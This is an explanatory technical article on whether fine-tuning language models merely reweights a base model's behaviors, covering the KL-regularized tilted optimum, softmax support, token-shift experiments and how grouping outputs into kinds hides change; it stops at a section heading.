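# What counts as a new behavior when fine-tuning is said only to reweight a pretrained model

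## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning only reweights?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its developers train it in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, most of them web pages. In fine-tuning, which many researchers now call post-training, the developers train the same network further on more selective material so that it answers questions, follows instructions or solves math problems more reliably. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning under discussion, usually straight after pretraining.

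Many researchers hold the reweighting thesis, the view that fine-tuning makes some of the base model's behaviors more frequent and others rarer but adds no new ones. People use the word "reweighting" for at least three different claims, and the truth of each depends on what one counts as a behavior.

### From next tokens to whole outputs

Language models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program draws a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. As Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the probability of a whole text is the product of these next-token probabilities. For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, the base model $p_0$ gives

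$$p_0(y|x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_0(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of an exact output is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks fast as the output gets longer. If a model gives each of a hundred tokens a probability of 0.9, the exact hundred-token output has a probability of about one in 38,000. So even a model that gives each token a high probability seldom writes the same long answer twice, and the rarity of one exact string doesn't show that the task is hard for the model.

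Lambert compares how a base model and a fine-tuned one continue the same prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, John McCain, an executive order and a note on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained from that model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. Both models had the fact, and a defender of the reweighting thesis would add that the base model could also have written Tülu's answer and that post-training only made it the usual one.

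### What the training methods do to the probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the network on example answers, adjusting it to make each token in an answer more probable given the tokens before it. The probabilities at each position must sum to one, so the combined probability of all other tokens falls by the same amount. The procedure is the same whether the examples come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, emphasize that SFT may therefore imitate answers that the base model would rarely or never have produced.

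In rejection fine-tuning, the training data comes from the model itself. Developers sample several answers to each question, discard the wrong ones and run supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the rest.

Reinforcement learning (RL) also trains on the model's own outputs, but gives each one a score, called the reward. The reward may come from a second model that imitates human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as comparing a final answer with the known solution. Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable and, in most versions, low-scoring ones less probable. A widely used version is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 64 in that paper's experiments. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses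 the result as the weight for every token in that answer.

Suppose one answer in a group of four is right and earns 1, while the others earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the rewards don't push the model in any direction. RL of this kind can therefore only reinforce what the model produces during training.

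*DeepSeekMath* describes SFT, rejection fine-tuning and GRPO with one formula, in which they differ by where the outputs come from and how much weight each output gets. SFT takes outputs from a fixed dataset and weights them equally. Rejection fine-tuning samples them from the starting model and gives wrong answers no weight. GRPO samples them from the current model and gives below-average answers negative weight. All three methods move probability between outputs, so "reweighting" can describe any of them, but they can't necessarily reach the same outputs, because they train on outputs from different sources.

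### The objective and its optimum

The mathematical case for the thesis rests on one standard objective. Researchers fine-tune for expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. For each prompt, training looks for the distribution $q$ that maximizes

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot|x)\big).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for output $y$, and the positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly departure from the base model is penalized. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's distribution is from the base model's. It is the average, over outputs sampled from the fine-tuned model, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable each output is under the fine-tuned model than under the base model. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the fine-tuned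 model always gives one answer, and the base model gave that answer a probability of one in eight, the divergence is the logarithm of 8, about 2.1. If the fine-tuned model ever produces an output that has zero probability under the base model, the divergence is infinite.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) observe in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best policy is to produce the single highest-scoring output every time, which eliminates the variety of the base model's text.

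With the penalty, the optimum is

$$q^*(y|x) = \frac{p_0(y|x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof is short; *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a version of it. Write out the divergence as a sum, bring the reward inside the logarithm, and the objective becomes

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q^*(\cdot|x)\big).$$

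The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $q = q^*$, so $q^*$ is the unique best distribution. It is the tilted distribution, obtained by multiplying each output's probability under the base model by the exponential of its scaled reward and then renormalizing.

Pure reweighting can change test scores slightly or dramatically. Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 1 percent of the time, and a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong one. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum raises the share of correct answers to 2.7 percent. With $\beta = 0.1$, it raises the share above 99 percent. Li and Liu derive the general condition from the ratio of two outputs' probabilities. A rare output becomes more likely than a common one once its reward advantage, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of the common output's base-model probability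 divided by the rare one's.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising probabilities based on evidence. The base model is the prior, the exponential of the scaled reward serves as the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. In their example, if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1, the optimum is exactly the distribution of base-model texts given that the text is inoffensive. On this reading, fine-tuning narrows down what the base model would have written anyway. The reweighting thesis in its purest form is that a text with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability after fine-tuning, just as no evidence can raise a Bayesian's zero prior.

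The formula describes the optimum for each prompt. A trained network may not reach it, because one set of parameters has to serve all prompts and because, as Korbak and colleagues say, the posterior may lie outside the distributions the network can represent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the result as something training approaches as it converges. It adds that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a chosen distance.

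### Three claims under one word

The formula most directly supports the claim that fine-tuning never raises an output's probability from zero. In other words, fine-tuning adds nothing to the model's support, the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. This is true of the tilted distribution because zero times any finite number is zero. Since the claim follows from arithmetic alone, it needs no experiment, but it also tells a developer little about what to expect.

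People who invoke the thesis usually mean the more useful claim that fine-tuning produces no kind of behavior that the base model could not practically have produced. Li and Liu use the term "accessible support" for the behaviors that can be reached within a given budget of samples or search. An output with a probability of one in a trillion is in the base model's support, but its users will never see it. Li and Liu call it elicitation when fine-tuning makes a reachable behavior more frequent, and creation when it makes an unreachable one reachable. The claim is false if fine-tuning ever creates a kind of behavior in this sense.

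The strongest claim is that fine-tuning teaches no new ability, but this doesn't follow from the formula. During RL, a person or program supplies the rewards that mark an answer as good. On a new problem nobody supplies rewards, and the network has to make good answers probable without them. If it succeeds, the tilted distribution may describe the result quite well, but the network may still have had to learn something to produce it.

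An argument from information theory runs into the same difficulty. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a model cannot create information by sampling from itself, and that passing human preference data through a reward model can only lose information. Yet training that does both regularly beats simpler training on the same preferences. The explanation they find most support for is that judging answers is often easier to learn than producing them, so learning a reward model first narrows the search for a model that produces good answers.

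Whether a behavior counts as new can depend on the test used. Suppose a home baker follows a recipe with twenty steps, gets each one right 70 percent of the time, and ruins the cake if any step fails. About one cake in 1,250 comes out. After some practice she gets each step right 98 percent of the time, and two cakes in three come out. The good cake is not new by the test of support, because it always had some chance of happening, but it is new by any practical test, because nobody would bake 1,250 cakes to get one. Whether she acquired an ability depends on whether the ability in question is whisking eggs or baking that cake. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) gives essentially this account of RL on reasoning problems: training may impart no novel knowledge, yet by making single steps more reliable, it unlocks what the paper calls "a genuinely new capability".

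### Five levels of description

The answer in the baker's case depends on whether the unit is the step or the cake. For language models, there are more options for what counts as one behavior. This choice is the level of description, and five levels recur in the debate.

| Level | What counts as one behavior | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | One next token in a given context | "Paris" after "The capital of France is" |
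| Whole output | One exact sequence of tokens | A particular proof, word for word |
| Skill | Success at a type of task, however worded | Adding two fractions |
| Strategy | A procedure for solving a class of problems, recognizable across many outputs | Substituting a solution back into the equation to check it |
| Persona | A stable set of traits across many contexts | Patience and warmth, whether the subject is tax or insomnia |

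The training methods operate at the lower end of this table. Lambert describes SFT as a per-token update and RL from human feedback as a response-level update. Neither objective contains a term for a skill, a strategy or a persona unless somebody designs a reward to measure one. Observers group the outputs into these categories and have some freedom in how they do it.

*Vero* (2026), a study of RL for reasoning about images, illustrates that freedom. It aimed to catalog general strategies, such as "systematic spatial enumeration", rather than particular steps, such as "counting three red cars". A language model compared each candidate behavior with the catalog so far. It added distinct skills, replaced narrower descriptions with more general ones, and discarded any candidate that was a subtype of an existing entry. Under that last rule, a model that learned to count cars after the catalog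 already held spatial enumeration would have shown no new behavior. The rule is sensible for building a catalog, but it also determines, before anyone looks at a fine-tuned model, much of what could count as new.

### Why the answer matters

Whether fine-tuning only reweights matters partly because it affects how well developers can predict the results of training. If fine-tuning can only amplify what a base model already produces within some realistic sampling budget, a developer can learn what training might bring out, including dangerous behavior, by sampling the base model heavily. Finding no dangerous behavior this way is much less reassuring if training can put new behaviors within reach.

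The other reason concerns how much credit pretraining and fine-tuning each deserve, and therefore where to put money and computing power. Lambert compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car. A good team can greatly improve the car over a season without replacing the chassis. His example is OLMoE Instruct, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions, although most of the pretraining stayed the same. But he expects the comparison to hold only for light fine-tuning. DeepSeek R1, the model that made RL on checkable problems famous, used 147,000 GPU hours for RL and 2.8 million for pretraining, and the share of computing power used for RL has grown since.

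Researchers cite conflicting evidence, as the survey of the dispute in *Capsule Lens* (2026) shows. *DeepSeekMath* found early on that RL made the model's majority answer right more often but did not raise pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. The paper concluded that RL seemed to promote correct answers already among the model's likely ones, without improving its fundamental capabilities. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), which calls new capabilities the overarching goal of post-training, reports that a variant of SFT keeps pass@k above the base model's up to very large $k$. These results do not fit the common picture of SFT as imitation and RL as discovery. Both concern whether a model succeeds within a given number of attempts, so they do not show whether any output started from a probability of zero. A gap in pass@k also does not by itself identify the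 skill or strategy behind it.

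## Does the claim say anything about tokens and whole outputs?

The reweighting thesis is nearly trivial at the two lowest levels of description, tokens and whole outputs, because every fine-tuned model satisfies it for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning.

### Nothing starts from zero

A language model computes its next-token probabilities with a function called the softmax. The network first gives each token $i$ in the vocabulary a score $z_i$, which can be any finite number. The softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

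$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Softmax exponentiates each token's logit, and the exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability in every context. The product of these probabilities along a finite output is also positive. In exact arithmetic, the base model's support therefore already contains every finite output that its vocabulary can spell, including correct proofs and nonsense, and fine-tuning can't add any more.

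An output of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.001, belongs to that set even though its probability is $10^{-600}$. A machine that had drawn a trillion outputs every second since the Big Bang would have had less than a one in $10^{570}$ chance of producing it. Li and Liu argue that, because of the softmax, strict support is too weak a notion for questions about capability.

### Any model is a tilt of any other

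The formula for the tilted distribution looks more demanding, because it ties the fine-tuned model to the base model through a reward. But it places no limit on what the reward may be. Take any distribution $q$ and define

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}.$$

Dividing this reward by $\beta$ and taking the exponential gives $q/p_0$. Multiplying by $p_0$ gives $q$, which sums to one, so $Z(x) = 1$ and the optimum is $q$. This holds whenever $p_0$ is positive wherever $q$ is, which the softmax guarantees.

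Direct preference optimization, which trains on human preferences without a separate reward model, is built on this identity. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) derives the same correspondence but cautions that although a model always has an implicit reward of this kind, its training didn't necessarily maximize any fixed reward. Li and Liu construct such a reward for SFT and add a similar caution, since SFT in practice simply fits the examples.

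The identity can't support the thesis because it also applies to a network with random parameters, which ends in a softmax too. A pretrained model is therefore a tilt of the untrained network, so by this standard pretraining only reweights random noise, yet nobody concludes that pretraining teaches nothing. Li and Liu place the boundary between elicitation and creation where $p_0$ reaches zero and the required reward becomes infinite, but a softmax never assigns zero probability. Raising the output with probability $10^{-600}$ to a probability of one half takes a reward of about $1{,}381\beta$, which is large but finite.

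The claim does rule out some outcomes if someone fixes $\beta$ and a bounded reward in advance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum can't multiply any output's probability by more than $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

Tiny changes to single tokens can use up almost all of that allowance. Suppose fine-tuning multiplies each of an output's 1,000 token probabilities by 1.01, for example from 0.900 to 0.909. The probability of the whole output then grows by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. A researcher who compared the two models token by token would probably conclude that fine-tuning had changed nothing.

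### Almost every long output is new

If "new" instead means that nobody has produced the output before, then almost every long output from a model is new, whether or not the model has been fine-tuned.

Researchers measure the novelty of generated text with n-grams, runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens. In *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) had four small language models continue passages and checked which n-grams had already appeared in the training data or earlier in the same text. For three models trained on Wikipedia articles, only 2 to 3 percent of word pairs were novel, compared with 6 percent in the human continuations. Nearly every n-gram longer than six words was novel. However, GPT-2, the largest of the four, sometimes reproduced training passages of more than 1,000 words.

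Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, repeated the exercise at a much larger scale. They checked whether text written by Pythia-12B, a base model, appeared anywhere in the 334 billion tokens of its training data. In the model's text, 8 percent of token pairs, 93 percent of 10-token runs and 99 percent of 100-token runs were novel. For human text written after the training data was collected, the figures were 5, 98 and 100 percent. The model copied long passages somewhat more often than people do, and many of those passages were software licenses and boilerplate code.

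So an unprecedented answer from a fine-tuned model isn't evidence about the fine-tuning. Nor is this kind of novelty desirable in itself. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model that generated random nonsense would score very high. Newer measures try to correct for this. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) combines n-gram originality with a quality rating, and *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) compares meanings instead of exact wording. Both move away from treating the exact string as the unit of behavior.

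### Sampling settings can create real zeros

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, but the sampling program can set some of those probabilities to zero. In top-k sampling, the program keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. In top-p sampling, it keeps the smallest group of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. A discarded token has a probability of exactly zero, and so does every output that would need it at that point.

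Suppose a base model gives three possible next tokens, A, B and C, probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. With $p = 0.95$, the program keeps A and B, so it can never choose C. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities to 0.86, 0.04 and 0.10, and the program now keeps A and C. The softmax probability of C has been reweighted from 4 to 10 percent, but users now see C about one time in ten where they never saw it before, and they no longer see B.

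Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, is the extreme case. Each model then has exactly one output per prompt, so any fine-tuning that changes this output adds to the support. Whether fine-tuning can add to the support, which the strictest form of the thesis forbids, therefore depends on a decoding setting that a user can change without retraining either model.

The proof that any distribution is a tilt of the base model also fails with these zeros, because the reward it requires becomes infinite. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares models under top-p sampling, where the zeros may leave the KL divergence undefined. It therefore uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two and is always finite.

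### Which tokens fine-tuning changes

Experiments can measure how far fine-tuning moves the token probabilities, so the thesis can be tested here. The usual design comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023). A fine-tuned chat model answers a question by greedy decoding. At each position, the researchers give the base model the question and the answer so far, then look up where it ranks the token that the chat model chose.

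Lin and colleagues put 1,000 questions to a chat version of Llama 2 and found that the base model ranked 77.7 percent of the chosen tokens first and 92.2 percent among its top three. The remaining tokens, which they call shifted, were often stylistic words, such as "Thank" and "However", or words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts mostly didn't shift. They concluded that this kind of training mainly teaches style and that the knowledge comes from the base model. *Nudging* (2024) reports a similar comparison on other model families, where the disagreements were concentrated at positions where the base model was unsure. The base model gave its top token a probability below one half at only 11 percent of positions, but those positions included over 80 percent of the shifted tokens.

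RL on checkable problems changes fewer tokens still. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin's categories and found that 5.5 percent of positions shifted after SFT and 0.2 percent after GRPO. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) let the base model write the text instead and recorded which token the RL-trained model ranked first. In four pairs of models working on math problems, the top token differed at roughly 1 to 4 percent of positions. At those positions, the RL model's choice ranked about second on average in the base model. The abstract says the new choice is always in the base model's top five, but the paper's own table puts it outside the top five at 0.01 to 0.12 percent of positions, which is up to six tokens in a 5,000-token response.

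Such small shares don't prove that the training taught the model nothing, because pretraining can produce similar ones. *ADEPT* (2025) studies continual pretraining, in which developers resume pretraining on new material, usually to add knowledge of a subject. For what it calls full pretraining, it reports shares close to those for SFT.

| Source | Training | Base model ranks the token first | Token outside the base model's top few |
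|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | SFT and RL from human feedback | 77.7% | 7.8% (top 3) |
| *The Imitation Game* | SFT | 78.9% | 5.5% (top 3) |
| *The Imitation Game* | GRPO | 95.1% | 0.2% (top 3) |
| *ADEPT* | Full pretraining, general knowledge | 75.6% | 5.6% (top 3) |
| *ADEPT* | Full pretraining, mathematics | 85.5% | 4.4% (top 3) |
| Akgül and colleagues | RL on math problems | 96–99% | 0.01–0.12% (top 5) |

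The models and test questions differ from row to row, so small differences between rows mean little. But if resumed pretraining leaves about 95 percent of tokens within the base model's top three, a similar figure for fine-tuning can't show that the fine-tuning added no knowledge. Most tokens in any text are easy to predict from the ones before them, and two competent models will agree on those even if they differ in other ways.

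The contrast between SFT and RL is better supported. Meng and colleagues also found it, using the whole next-token distribution instead of ranks. They compared Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model from Alibaba, with two RL-trained versions of it. One was trained with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the KL penalty and lets improbable tokens gain probability faster. Its distribution barely differed from the base model's at more than 83 percent of positions, and the other version's barely differed at more than 98 percent. SFT changed the distribution at many more positions. Where DAPO had changed the distribution substantially, about 5 percent of the new top tokens had started with a probability below 0.01, compared with almost none for the other version. The DAPO model was also much stronger, and Meng and colleagues say that raising such improbable tokens may matter to its success.

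### How a few tokens redirect a whole text

Each token a model writes becomes part of the text it continues from, so one early change can alter everything after it. Token-by-token comparisons miss this effect because both models get the same preceding text at every position. Suppose a fine-tuned model opens its answer with "Sorry". The comparison counts that token as shifted, but perhaps very few after it, because a base model given an apology to continue will probably refuse too. The count shows almost no change, even though the user got a refusal instead of help.

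Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured the effect by mixing two models. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a version of it trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American high-school mathematics competition. The base model solved 10.0 percent of the problems on an average attempt and the RL model 19.3 percent. The researchers then used both models to generate each response, taking the RL model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differed and sampling from the base model everywhere else. Only about 4 percent of the tokens came from the RL model, yet accuracy rose to 18.4 percent, about nine tenths of the way to the RL model's score. The average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, almost as long as the RL model's own.

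Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between base and RL models in both directions on 2024 AIME problems. For the less altered of their two RL models, putting about 38 of its tokens into each base-model response raised accuracy from 8 percent to over 25 percent, matching the RL model. Putting about 29 of the base model's tokens into each RL-model response brought accuracy back to 8 percent. Many of the swapped tokens would look interchangeable to a human reader.

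Akgül and colleagues found that correcting the base model's disagreements with the RL model reproduced the RL model's accuracy exactly, but this result was almost guaranteed. Under greedy decoding, replacing the base model's token wherever the two models disagree produces the RL model's answer word for word. Their control is more informative. When they inserted random alternatives from the base model's top 20 tokens instead, accuracy was no better than the base model's and often worse.

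The choice of token therefore matters, and simple rules don't reproduce the RL model's choices. The RL model in Zhang and colleagues' study wrote "Wait" nearly six times per response, often before checking a step, while the base model seldom used the word. When the researchers forced "Wait" into the base model's text at fixed kinds of places, accuracy fell from 10.0 to 4.5 percent. Forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the RL model habitually did, raised accuracy to 13.2 percent, about a third of the full gain. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found a larger effect on an easier set of math problems, where the base and RL models differed most at the first two tokens and supplying the opening recovered most of the gain. Problem difficulty may explain the difference, since the longer solutions that harder problems need leave more places to go wrong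 after a good start.

The same few tokens have an enormous effect on the probability of the whole output. In a response of 6,500 tokens, 4 percent is 260 tokens. If the base model gives each of those a probability of 0.3, the RL model gives each 0.9, and the two models agree everywhere else, then the whole response is $3^{260}$, or about $10^{124}$, times more probable under the RL model.

Much of a factor like that may come from phrasing. Zhang and colleagues looked at 38 correct responses that their mixed program wrote to problems the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. About three quarters of the 9,099 substitutions that altered the text replaced one ordinary content word with another, often as a paraphrase. Others turned a conclusion into a check, and in one response this exposed a double-counted case. The researchers don't claim that RL created reasoning the base model lacked.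 Finding out would require separating the substitutions that changed the solution from those that only reworded it, which can't be done from token counts or string probabilities.

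## What happens to the claim when outputs are grouped into kinds?

Debates about fine-tuning are usually about kinds of behavior, such as whether a model now checks its work or solves equations by a better method, rather than exact strings. Each kind covers an enormous number of outputs. The formula for the tilted distribution describes single outputs, and it also holds for kinds, but at that level it can hide much of what fine-tuning changed.

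### The rule for kinds

Let a function $f$ sort every output into exactly one kind, $b = f(x,y)$, using only the prompt and the output. The base model's probability of a kind is the sum of the probabilities of its outputs:

$$P_0(b|x) = \sum_{y:\, f(x,y)=b} p_0(y|x).$$

To find the kind's probability after fine-tuning, add up the tilted probabilities of the same outputs:

$$P^*(b|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \sum_{y:\, f(x,y)=b} p_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

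Now multiply and divide by $P_0(b|x)$. The ratio $p_0(y|x)/P_0(b|x)$ is the probability that the base model writes $y$, given that it writes something of kind $b$. The sum therefore becomes an average over the base model's outputs of that kind:

$$P^*(b|x) = P_0(b|x)\, \frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid b\big]}{Z(x)}.$$

Since $Z(x)$ is the same average taken over all outputs, a kind grows when its average multiplier is above the overall average. Setting $R(x,b) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[e^{r/\beta} \mid b]$ gives back the original formula, with $R$ as the effective reward of the kind:

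$$P^*(b|x) = \frac{P_0(b|x)\, e^{R(x,b)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

So the reweighting form still holds however coarsely outputs are grouped in this way, and a kind with a base probability of zero stays at zero. As with single outputs, this restriction excludes very little, because the softmax gives every output a probability above zero.

The derivation uses only elementary probability, and closely related results appear in the literature. *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) notes that, for models that turn random noise into an output, tilting the noise by the reward of the resulting output gives the same $Z$ as tilting the outputs directly. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version for reasoning methods under an extra assumption that changes the result considerably.

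### Three ways to solve a problem

Suppose a base model answers a math problem in one of three ways. It usually guesses, sometimes uses a standard method that works half the time, and once in 10,000 attempts uses a method that always works. A correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong answer gets 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Before renormalizing, the tilt multiplies the probability of each correct output by $e^{10}$, or about 22,026, and leaves the probability of each wrong output unchanged. Guesses are right 1% of the time, so their average multiplier is $0.01 \times 22{,}026 + 0.99$, or about 221.

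| Method | Share before | Correct before | Average multiplier | Share after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 90% | 1% | 221 | 15.3% | 99.6% |
| Standard method | 9.99% | 50% | 11,014 | 84.5% | over 99.99% |
| Rare method | 0.01% | 100% | 22,026 | 0.17% | 100% |

Overall accuracy rises from 5.9 to 99.9 percent, yet the model still almost never uses the one method that always works. Training rewards correct answers, and the other two methods already produce plenty of them. Li and Liu give the condition for a rare output to overtake a common one, and the effective reward extends this condition to kinds of output. The average multiplier for the method that always works is only twice that for the standard method, so the ratio of its use to the standard method's rises only from 1:999 to about 1:500.

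A smaller $\beta$ doesn't help. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that as $\beta$ falls toward zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base model's distribution restricted to correct outputs. Correct outputs keep their original proportions, so the rare method can never exceed 0.01/5.905, or 0.17 percent of the total. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point and proposes raising the reward of good but improbable outputs. In the example, a bonus of about 0.62 for using the rare method would make it as likely as the standard method, at roughly 46 percent each.

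The outcome also depends on how often the other kinds of output succeed. If the guesses and the standard method always failed, the same rare method would rise from 0.01 percent to 69 percent at the same $\beta$. A developer therefore needs to know more than a behavior's base rate and reward to predict how far fine-tuning will raise it.

Sorting outputs by method can also hide a change within one method, as the guesses show. A researcher who sorted them this way would report that guessing fell from 90 to 15 percent of outputs, and might conclude that fine-tuning had only changed how often the model chose each method. But the accuracy of the guesses rose from 1 to 99.6 percent. They still look like guesses, perhaps because they give an answer without any working, but a model that is right 99.6 percent of the time is not getting its answers by chance. Reweighting accurately describes the change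 in how often the model uses each method, but leaves out the rise in accuracy, which is the most surprising part of the change.

### When each method keeps its success rate

Chen and colleagues assume that training changes how often a model chooses each method but not how often the method succeeds. The optimum then multiplies each method's share by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is the method's success rate. That factor is the exponential of the method's average reward. The full tilt instead uses the average of the exponentials, which is larger whenever the method succeeds only some of the time.

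In the example, the shares become 5.5 percent for guessing, 82.3 percent for the standard method and 12.2 percent for the rare one. Halving $\beta$ to 0.05 raises the rare method's share to 95.7 percent, and the share approaches 100 percent as $\beta$ approaches zero. When the chance of a correct guess can't increase, the only way to score higher is to switch methods.

The full tilt may describe a problem that the model sees repeatedly in training, where it can learn which answer earns the reward. On a new problem, the model has no way to tell which guess will be correct, so a fixed success rate for each kind of output is probably closer to what carries over from training.

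Chen and colleagues also have some evidence for their assumption. They compared models before and after RL on number puzzles, long sums and harder math problems. A language model sorted most of the solutions into patterns, and fixed rules sorted the long sums. To estimate a pattern's success rate, they gave each model the beginning of a solution that followed the pattern and let it finish. The more successful patterns became more common after RL. They report that success rates within a pattern sometimes hardly changed, most clearly on the number puzzles, and they caution that the machine-made categories need further validation.

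Even when the optimum favors the best method, training may take very long to reach it. In their simplified model of training, a second-best method can grow first and hold the best one back. The waiting time they derive can grow faster than exponentially in the combined base share of all methods except the second-best, divided by the base share of the best. This ratio is 6 in their example of a slow case and about 9,000 for the three methods above.

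### Coarser descriptions never show more change

The KL divergence measures the amount of change at each level of description. Write $q$ for the fine-tuned model's distribution over outputs and $Q$ for its distribution over kinds. The probability of an output is the probability of its kind times the probability of that output within the kind. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models therefore splits into two parts, and averaging over the fine-tuned model's outputs gives

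$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_0) + \sum_b Q(b|x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\cdot|x,b)\,\|\,p_0(\cdot|x,b)\big).$$

The sum on the right measures the change within kinds. It can't be negative, so the divergence between the grouped distributions is never larger than the divergence between the full ones. This is the data-processing inequality for KL divergence, and it also implies that merging kinds never increases the measured change.

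For the worked example with the full tilt, the figures are as follows, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

| How the outputs are sorted | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Every output separately | 2.82 |
| Correct or wrong | 2.82 |
| By method | 1.54 |
| Rare method or anything else | 0.003 |

Grouping outputs by correctness hides none of the change, because the reward depends only on correctness and the tilt leaves the proportions within the correct and incorrect groups unchanged. Grouping by method hides 1.28 nats, almost half the change. A researcher who looked only for the rare method would find almost no change, even though the model's accuracy had risen from 6 to nearly 100 percent.

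A claim that fine-tuning changed little is incomplete without saying how finely the outputs are grouped. A researcher who wants the change to look small can lower the divergence by merging categories, and it reaches zero when all outputs are in one kind.

### The cost of making a rare kind common

It is tempting to read a small divergence as proof that fine-tuning added nothing. The inequality shows why that is a mistake. Suppose a kind has base probability $A$ and fine-tuning raises it to $\mu$. Sort the outputs into that kind and everything else, and the divergence between the two models must be at least

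$$\kappa(\mu) = \mu \log\frac{\mu}{A} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-A}.$$

Dymetman derives this expression for correct and incorrect outputs and shows that the tilted distribution attains it. No model with a success rate of $\mu$ is closer to the base model than the tilted distribution is. When $A$ is one in a million and $\mu$ is 90 percent, the first term is about 12.34 and the second about −0.23, for a total of 12.1 nats per prompt.

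That averages 0.012 nats per token over a 1,000-token answer. The KL divergence rises with the logarithm of the behavior's rarity, so each further tenfold increase in rarity adds only about 2.1 nats. For a one-in-a-billion behavior, the divergence would be 18.3 nats.

A change of style can produce a larger divergence than making a rare behavior common, so the size of a difference in nats doesn't measure whether it matters to anybody. If the base model makes 100 independent choices in a long answer, each between two equally likely spellings or synonyms, and fine-tuning makes it always pick the same option for each, the divergence is $100 \log 2$, or 69 nats. That is more than five times the 12.1 nats needed to turn a one-in-a-million behavior into the usual one.

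The main difficulty is that training has to sample an output of the one-in-a-million kind before it can reward it. The KL penalty in the objective is hardly an obstacle. If the rare kind earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the tilt raises the rare kind's probability to 90 percent at a $\beta$ of about 0.06. Values used in practice can be much smaller, which weakens the penalty further. Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example.

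### RL's Razor

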